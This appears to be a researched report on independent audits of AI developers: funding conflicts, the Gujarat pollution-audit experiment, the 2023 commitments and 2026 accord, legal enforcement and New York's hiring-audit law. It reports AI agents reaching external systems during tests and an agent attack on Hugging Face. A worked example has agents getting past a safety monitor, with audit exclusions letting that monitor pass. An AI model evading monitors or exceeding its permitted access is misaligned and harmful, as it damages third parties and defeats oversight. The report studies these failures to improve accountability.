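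AVERI avoids taking cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that six developers had supplied credits. Brundage names five that had offered them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. His list of donors includes the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, the non-profit Fathom and several individuals, none of whom provides a majority of the funding.

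The donors also include current employees of frontier companies below executive level, whose money METR would refuse. Kahn quotes Brundage's view that these donors would love to see more accountability. That is plausible, since employees who give money to promote outside audits are unlikely to be doing so to help their employer. But METR's rule is easier for outsiders to trust, because they do not have to guess at donors' motives.

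AIUC is a more awkward donor because it would gain customers for its certificates and insurance if audits became normal. This matters little while AVERI only publishes research. However, Brundage expects AVERI to put informal pressure on auditors to improve their work, and AIUC might be one of the firms that need that pressure.

Philanthropy can also bias an evaluator in the other direction. METR's donors presumably think that AI could be dangerous, and a sceptic might suspect METR of looking for danger to please them. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, which is some evidence against this suspicion.

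### Where staff come from and where they go

Many of the people who know how to examine a frontier developer learned by working for one. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, and Barnes worked there too. When Barnes left, she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company, though she later understood from legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. She has since sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest with her work at METR.

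Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to deal with than those over past ones. An evaluator can sell shares, but a disclosure form won't show that someone hopes for an offer from the company under review. Kahn reports that developers often hire away the few people who have the right mix of skills. Barnes says pay at AI companies has risen so fast that fundraising limits METR's recruiting.

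Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move from developers to auditors or from auditors to developers. If auditors had to wait a year before joining a company they had audited, they would gain less by doing it a favour. The wait would also discourage some good people from becoming auditors, which is a serious drawback in a field with so few auditors.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

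The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

An auditor has more to lose from a critical report if it also sells consulting to the company it audits. If the auditor of the résumé tool also sold the vendor $300,000 of advice each year, and a critical report put both contracts at equal risk, its expected loss from that report would rise from $40,000 to $160,000. The auditor might also have to criticise safeguards that its own colleagues had designed. AIUC has a similar conflict when it tests safeguards that it helped a company improve.

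In 2002 the US Congress restricted the services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and put auditors of public companies under the supervision of a new non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The client still hires and pays the auditor.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence than a single scandal can of how much it matters who pays the auditor. Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to both the plant and the state regulator.

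The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that should have cost about 40,000, which suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements.

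Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants in the old system and randomly placed 233 in a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
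- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

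The researchers also ran back-checks at some plants in the old system and found that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. For particulates, the fine dust in smoke, J-PAL reports that auditors in the old system found violations at 7 per cent of plants, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

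Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement cannot have come only from attracting more honest firms.

The plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

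The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audit system, according to 3ie, which supported the study.

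The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. If auditors had received higher pay without back-checks, they could have gone on inventing readings. Plants would still have looked for auditors known to be lenient if there had been back-checks but no random assignment.

### How far the result applies to AI

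The conflict of interest carries over to AI audits. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires the auditor directly, and their examples of the problem include certification against ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 42001. They warn that their findings may not apply in other sectors, but J-PAL thinks it reasonable to assume that similar reforms would produce similar results elsewhere.

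For AI, the more cautious view seems wiser. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard way of measuring it, so when an auditor and a back-checker disagree widely and repeatedly, someone has probably done the work badly. Some AI audits can be checked in nearly the same way. A second auditor who gave the résumé tool the same test résumés should get nearly the same impact ratio, as long as the vendor had kept the same version. But another team would need weeks of access to the same confidential evidence to back-check METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, and it might honestly reach a different conclusion.

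The Gujarat regulator could also order a plant to accept its assigned auditor, whereas a company can cancel a voluntary audit if it dislikes the auditor assigned. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits and the regulator could close plants that refused, about 30 per cent of sampled plants submitted no report in a typical year.

The plants cut their pollution because the regulator might punish them. If nobody could act on the findings of an AI audit, a more truthful audit would give the company less reason to change than the plants had. We can't use the 29 per cent figure to estimate how often AI auditors mislead anyone, because it comes from a market where the usual fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

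### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of client-paid audits reply that an auditor must protect its reputation, because nobody will pay for the approval of a firm known to approve everything. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, examined this argument in Gujarat by measuring the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants in the old system had chosen for themselves. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, although the gap was statistically significant for only seven.

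More accurate firms seemed to benefit. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12 per cent more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Its clients also faced about 22 per cent fewer costly penalties. The researchers attribute this to cleaner plants hiring accurate auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide, while dirtier plants bought lenient reports.

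Reputation therefore kept a few honest firms in business without making the wider market honest. It helped only because the regulator knew which auditors were good. An employer comparing two résumé tools usually doesn't know this, and may treat a pass from a careless auditor the same as one from a strict auditor.

A market with a few famous firms might do better, because each has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration improves incentives, but they cite research on credit ratings by Strobl and Xia that gives a reason to be wary of relying on concentration. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

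Reputation probably protects METR's work better than it protects a consultancy's. Many of METR's readers can criticise its methods, and its income comes from people who want accurate findings rather than from the companies it reviews.

### Pooled money and assigned auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose a system similar to Gujarat's for frontier developers. Each large company would pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest 0.05 per cent, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding.

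Pooling would weaken each company's influence over its assessor without removing it. If five developers contributed equally, one that threatened to leave would put a fifth of the fund at risk. That is a much smaller share than the whole fee an auditor could lose when a developer pays it directly, but the fund's managers would still notice the loss. A compulsory levy would remove the threat, but Koivula and Tlaie present the fund as voluntary.

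Assigning the auditor matters at least as much as pooling the money, because a company that can still choose will prefer assessors it expects to be lenient, whoever pays them. In practice, though, few organisations can examine a frontier developer. Random assignment would often produce the wrong auditor, such as a specialist in biological weapons for an audit of deceptive models, so the assigning body would need to pick from a shortlist suited to the job. Brundage suggested to Kahn that audit teams could combine people from audit firms, security testers, non-profits and universities, which could lengthen that list.

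Brundage and colleagues support standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Standard terms would be easier to introduce than a fund to pay auditors. They would stop a developer from asking one auditor after another for a veto over publication until one agreed, but the developer could still choose the friendliest auditor among those who accepted the terms.

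Rotating auditors looks like a weaker safeguard. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, perhaps because an auditor who has to leave one plant needs a reputation for leniency to attract the next. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation is also expensive when the work is complicated, since a new audit team at Anthropic would have to relearn much of what METR's staff learned in eleven weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Koivula and Tlaie would still rotate assessors after a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies.

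### Registers, qualifications and discipline

The White House accord of 2026 does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs, so higher standards for voluntary audits have to come from the profession itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify them.

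The study recommends certification in separate tracks, so that auditors of financial models would not need the same training as auditors of social media. It also warns that certification is not a "silver bullet" and calls for strong professional norms and an ethical culture alongside it. Because the study relies on fifteen interviews, it can identify the main disagreements in a young field but not how common each view is.

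Better training should reduce the number of incompetent audits, but it would do less about dishonest ones, since Gujarat's auditors already had degrees in subjects such as environmental engineering and chemistry. The study also recommends that standards and training show how assurance supports clients' business priorities as well as accountability. That makes sense when few companies have to buy an audit, but it might make independence harder, because auditors who promise to help their clients' sales will find it harder to deliver bad news.

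A public register would help readers more if it covered auditors' financial ties as well as their qualifications. For example, it could list who paid for each audit, what else the auditor sold to that client and how much of the auditor's income came from its largest client. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory. Disclosure lets a careful buyer discount a doubtful report, but it does not change the auditor's incentives.

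Professional discipline can change those incentives if someone checks the auditors' work. The Gujarat regulator could already strike off auditors for false reports, but it considered the reports too unreliable to use and mostly reviewed them as a formality, so auditors had little reason to fear being struck off. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. If it re-examined a random sample of audits, it would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks.

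They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. Developers have the most money to give, but a developer that funded these assessments directly would be paying someone to judge its own auditor. It would need to give through a pooled fund and have no say over which audits the assessors picked.

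## What holds a company to an audit it has promised?

Leading AI companies have twice promised the White House that outsiders would examine their models, in 2023 and in September 2026. Neither promise is a law or a contract that a customer could enforce. A company that broke one would mainly risk embarrassment, unless its conduct also broke a general law, such as the ban on deceiving consumers.

### The commitments of 2023

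Seven companies made the first set of promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first of the eight commitments was to have both staff and outsiders red-team models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Other commitments included sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and publishing what the models can and cannot do.

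The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its promise. When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues graded all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the eight commitments. The indicators include whether a company arranges external red-teaming and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 decisions and settled the rest with their colleagues.

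A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised. Leaks and press reports did not count.

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
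| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average score was about 53 per cent. A company could score low without breaking its promises, because most of the commitments did not oblige it to publish anything. It might, for example, guard its weights well without disclosing how. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights, and some of them barely develop models of their own. Scores could also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, several of them because they make no models that generate either.

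The scores on individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming that covered all the risks named in the commitments. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy can't easily explain those zeros, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership may have helped, because the Forum publishes guidance on keeping such promises. But its members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents. The commitments also suited their business better than Adobe's or Palantir's.

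Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the fact that the White House created no way to monitor the promises. They recommend that future commitments fit each company's business and name a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report after about six months. The report might show whether a company had changed anything because of its promise, which readers cannot tell from the scores.

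Developers still cite the 2023 promises in debates over regulation. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, lists them among the existing US building blocks of a frontier safety framework.

### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached external systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, one page of it for signatures, that creates no new regulatory requirements.

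As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out, each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
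- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The chief executives of Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and its president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards.

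Eleven of the 16 companies that made the earlier promises did not sign. Most of them do not compete to build the most capable models, so their absence matters little. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters more, because both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, develop large models, and sell access to other companies' models.

The accord is more specific about outside checks than the 2023 commitments were. Those commitments called for red-teaming, which need not end in any conclusion. The accord's third layer calls for an assessor to judge whether particular controls work and report to the board committee. But Nvidia mainly sells chips, and its executives accepted the same four layers as the developers who buy them. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments for the same problem of treating different kinds of business alike.

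### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments from the White House's statement:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to check model safety | 31 December 2026 |
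| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The last commitment is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold the board review by that date. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

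The deadlines also cause problems. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards, so the two may sign a contract before anyone has written the criteria. The first board reviews are due a month after the hiring deadline, but METR's staff needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to answer one question. A board committee that meets in January will probably have little or nothing from a newly hired auditor to help it judge whether the controls work.

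### Who has hired an auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both named outside evaluators and linked them to the accord. Anthropic announced its arrangements with METR, SecureBio and Accenture on 15 October. It was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, among them METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge and that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge.

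If he is right, the accord may have given OpenAI an easier promise to keep. A company that has made both a demanding pledge and a vague one can truthfully report that it kept the vague one, even if it did not keep the other.

It is also hard to credit the accord for either company's arrangements, because Anthropic had committed to more outside assessment earlier in September and Altman had followed. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (the December statement's name for Musk's company) will be a better test of the accord. The Jerusalem Post's report of the December meeting names no auditor for any of them. If they hire capable auditors by the end of the year and give them real access, the accord will have achieved something beyond what Anthropic and Altman had already promised.

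There is some doubt even about what counts as hiring an auditor. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", while the December statement mentions only an "external auditor". METR has avoided calling its work auditing. The White House probably did not intend to exclude METR, but the two documents leave the companies to decide who qualifies.

### What the accord leaves undefined

According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the assessor's task is to determine whether controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer builds a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to reach outside systems, and the monitor catches half, an auditor who applied the accord literally would find no fault. The minimum standards due in January could solve this if they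 are demanding and the same for every company, but the White House called them "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own.

The accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit. Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, points out that it does not define independence or address conflicts of interest either. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a specialist team months of access to transcripts and staff, while the other might pay a consultancy to spend two days reading its policies, including some the consultancy had helped write.

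Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties before work begins, published methods, and outside review of their work. She also thinks accreditation should play a part where it suits the job. Schellman would gain from these rules because it sells accredited assurance and already meets many such requirements, while a small research group might find them expensive. Desai also calls the AICPA's joint offering with AIUC promising, and Schellman was the first firm to audit against AIUC's standard. The gaps she identifies are real, and anyone can confirm them by reading the accord. Her business interest is a better reason to question her remedies than her account of the gaps, especially accreditation, which would not by itself give an auditor the skills to examine a frontier model.

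Under Anthropic's own definition of independence, its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic can change it at any time, and it does not bind the other five companies.

The accord does not require anyone to publish an assessment. It describes the four layers as a way to give customers and the public confidence, but under its terms the auditor reports to the board committee. Customers and the public would have to rely on the committee or the company to tell them what the auditor found.

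There is also no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The government could still pressure a company in other ways, such as favouring its competitors when buying software. The December meeting shows that officials are at least following up, which is more than Wang and colleagues found for the 2023 commitments.

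### The case that it is a start

Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei also stressed it was only a start, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

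A reasonable argument for beginning this way is that nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, and a detailed law passed in September might have locked in a poor method. Six companies trying different arrangements could find out which kinds of access and which auditors uncover the most faults. The companies also set their first deadlines within ten weeks of signing, while Congress was deadlocked.

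This argument depends on the companies sharing what they learn. If six audits take place and nobody publishes the scope, the method or the results, legislators will know little more in 2027 than they did in 2026. Political support for the next step is also uncertain. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. She also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers an earlier congressional report's proposals for AI legislation obsolete.

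### One bad result, followed through the process

Suppose a signatory's auditor tests the monitor that should stop AI agents from reaching outside systems. The auditor stages 200 attempts, and the monitor catches 150, or 75 per cent, which is below the company's internal standard of 90 per cent.

| Step | Must anyone publish the result? | Must anyone fix the monitor? | Must anyone tell a regulator? | Must anyone pay those harmed? |
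|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor sends a draft to the company | No | Not yet | No | No harm so far |
| The company disputes the result | No | Not while the dispute lasts | No | No harm so far |
| The board committee receives the report | No | Yes, under the accord, but with no deadline or penalty | No | No harm so far |
| An agent evades the monitor and damages another firm's systems | Not under the accord | Yes, under the accord, again with no deadline or penalty | Not under the accord, but possibly under state law | Only if a court orders it or the company settles |

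The dispute could decide whether the monitor passes. Suppose the company argues that 35 of the 50 attempts its monitor missed were unrealistic, and the auditor agrees to exclude them. The monitor would then have caught 150 of 165 attempts, or 91 per cent, which is enough to pass. The exclusions may be justified, since a badly designed test can make a good monitor look poor. But the auditor might also have agreed to them to keep the contract. Nobody could judge without reading about the excluded attempts, and the accord does not require the auditor to tell even the board committee about them.

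If the auditor holds firm, the committee should ensure that the company repairs the monitor, but it can do this only if its members have real power. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who insist on an expensive repair. The committee could also let the company delay the repair for a year and keep the agents running until then. If the agents make 40 real attempts a month and the monitor still misses a quarter of them, about 120 would get past it during the delay.

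Customers might not hear about any of this. A large business might have a contract that requires the developer to report serious security faults, but someone who uses a chatbot at home would not. The task force might not hear either, because the dates it agreed with the companies cover hiring and planning, not reporting findings.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a small software firm and causes $2 million of damage. The firm has to discover where the attack came from, hire lawyers and prove that the developer was at fault. The auditor's report would be its best evidence, but the firm may not know the report exists.

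### Audit washing

In its 2021 publicity, HireVue contradicted its auditor by calling the audited assessment "representative". This came close to audit washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to suggest more than it established. A narrow audit is not in itself audit washing. Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics left out a great deal, but the auditors published a list of the omissions.

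The company in the example could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had tested its safeguards under the White House accord and that they had passed. A customer would probably conclude that the company's AI is safe to use. But the auditor tested one monitor with 165 staged attempts and did not examine, for example, whether the model gives dangerous medical advice.

A more informative notice would include the version tested, the number of attempts, the required result and the 35 exclusions, all in about four sentences. A company with a good result could publish such a notice with little risk to its trade secrets. But it might have to leave out which kinds of attempt succeeded, because some details of a monitor's weaknesses would help attackers.

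A promise to hold an audit can mislead before any audit begins. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. An announcement that a company has "signed the accord" is weak evidence of its safety, because the six signatories took no entry test and provided no evidence when they signed.

If companies are punished too readily for such claims, their lawyers may advise them to keep quiet about their audits or not to commission any. It would be better to judge a claim by whether readers can check it, and a company can most easily meet that test by publishing the auditor's summary unedited.

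### The Federal Trade Commission and TRUSTe

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, act against deceptive business practices. The FTC generally asks whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. It considers the overall impression, so the law can cover audit washing even when each of a company's statements is literally true.

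The closest precedent is the FTC's case against a certifier, TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. TRUSTe told the public that it re-checked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement over its allegation that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process.

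The FTC's case against TRUSTe shows that a certifier can face a deception claim over its own checks. The FTC had to show only that TRUSTe had not done what it said it did, not that any of the websites had misused personal data. That is much easier than proving that an AI model is unsafe. An AI certifier that promised quarterly tests and skipped them would be open to a similar claim.

The case is less impressive as a deterrent. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed check, and the settlement came eight years after the first one. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an order from an earlier settlement over its privacy claims.

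The FTC would have a harder case against a signatory that has no auditor on 1 January 2027 than it had against TRUSTe. A broken promise is not necessarily deceptive, because the company may have sincerely planned to keep it. The White House, not the companies, published the list of deadlines, and few consumers choose a chatbot because of it. The FTC's case would be much stronger if the company's website said an independent auditor was assessing its controls when none was.

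The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The omission does not reduce the FTC's powers, but the agency may hesitate to pursue companies over an accord the president has praised. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state consumer protection laws and do not answer to the president.

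### What companies must tell investors

Further rules bar listed companies from making false statements about facts that matter to investors, or from leaving out facts when the omission makes their statements misleading. These rules apply to Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed the accord.

The rules deal better with false claims about audits than with silence about them. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, but that a half-truth can. If the company whose monitor caught 75 per cent of attempts mentions no audit in its reports to investors, it has probably not broken this rule. If it writes that an independent auditor examined its controls, but omits that they failed, investors have a much better argument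 that it has. A company with a bad result therefore has a reason not to mention the audit.

Other rules require companies to disclose certain risks, particularly when they first sell shares. Duball, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and noted that its systems' autonomy could increase the potential for harm. Such warnings protect a company from the complaint that it hid the danger, but they can be so general that they reveal little. An investor who reads that AI agents may cause harm does not learn that an auditor found a monitor missing a quarter of the attempts.

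Regulators have acted against false claims about AI before. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over false or misleading statements about how they used AI. Larger payments are possible when a company's share price falls sharply after a false claim is exposed. But the money goes to the government or to shareholders, so the small software firm whose systems the agent damaged would receive nothing unless it owned shares.

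### Lawsuits after harm

People and companies harmed by AI have to rely mainly on ordinary lawsuits. OpenAI faces at least two over the Hugging Face attack. One is a class action, a suit on behalf of a group of people, in a San Francisco court. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a Californian law against computer misuse and reject the defence that the agents acted on their own. The state of California filed the other on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

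When courts decide whether a company was careless, they often put great weight on whether it could have foreseen the harm, and an audit can affect that judgment. If an auditor had told a developer in May that its monitor missed a quarter of its agents' attempts, and an agent got past that monitor in July, the developer would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the break-in. Warnings from staff can have the same effect. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack, and that the company ignored them.

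The same logic gives companies a reason to avoid audits, or to have their lawyers commission them in the hope of keeping the results out of court. When O'Neil audited hiring tools, she lost clients who feared the results would be used against them in court. A public promise like the accord makes it harder for a company to skip the audit altogether, because journalists will ask on 1 January who the auditor is. It does much less to stop the company from excluding its riskiest systems.

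A promised audit might help a plaintiff even if it never took place. The plaintiff could argue that a company that publicly called outside assessment "critical", as the signatories did, knew what a careful developer should do. The company could reply that it chose to promise more than the law required, and that courts should not punish it for falling short of a voluntary standard. If courts readily accepted the plaintiff's argument, fewer companies would make such promises.

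Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that reducing the harm from AI requires strong legal liability and regulation, and an end to the race between developers. Liability works best when the damage is large and the victim can identify who caused it. Hugging Face could identify who attacked it because OpenAI disclosed the attack. In the earlier example, the small software firm might find only that an unknown program had used a stolen password. The developer would have no alert identifying the program, because its own monitor had missed the attempt.

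## Do legally required audits work better?

When no law requires an audit, a company can skip it, narrow it or keep the results private. A law could in principle prevent all three. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, long enough for researchers and a state auditor to check how the law has worked. Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of frontier developers, and the first are not due until 2028.

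### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Employers are responsible for the audit even when a vendor built the tool and holds the data, largely because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere.

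The auditor calculates impact ratios by comparing how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The audit covers combined groups such as Black women, which Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics did not, but it does not cover age or disability.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 51 men and 49 women score above the median. The required audit would report a ratio of 49/51, or 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women to men interviewed is 6/14, or 0.43.

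The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains who may do the audit. Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The city does not approve or list auditors. The employer or the vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee, so the main conflicts of interest in voluntary audits remain under the law.

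The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people the auditor could not assign to a group. The employer can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

The guidance also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. In the earlier example of two employers, one had an impact ratio of 0.70, but the pooled ratio was 0.97. That employer could comply with Local Law 144 by publishing the pooled ratio.

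The law sets no passing score. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.75 can publish it and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit or the notices, so one violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for these audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. With some help from the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

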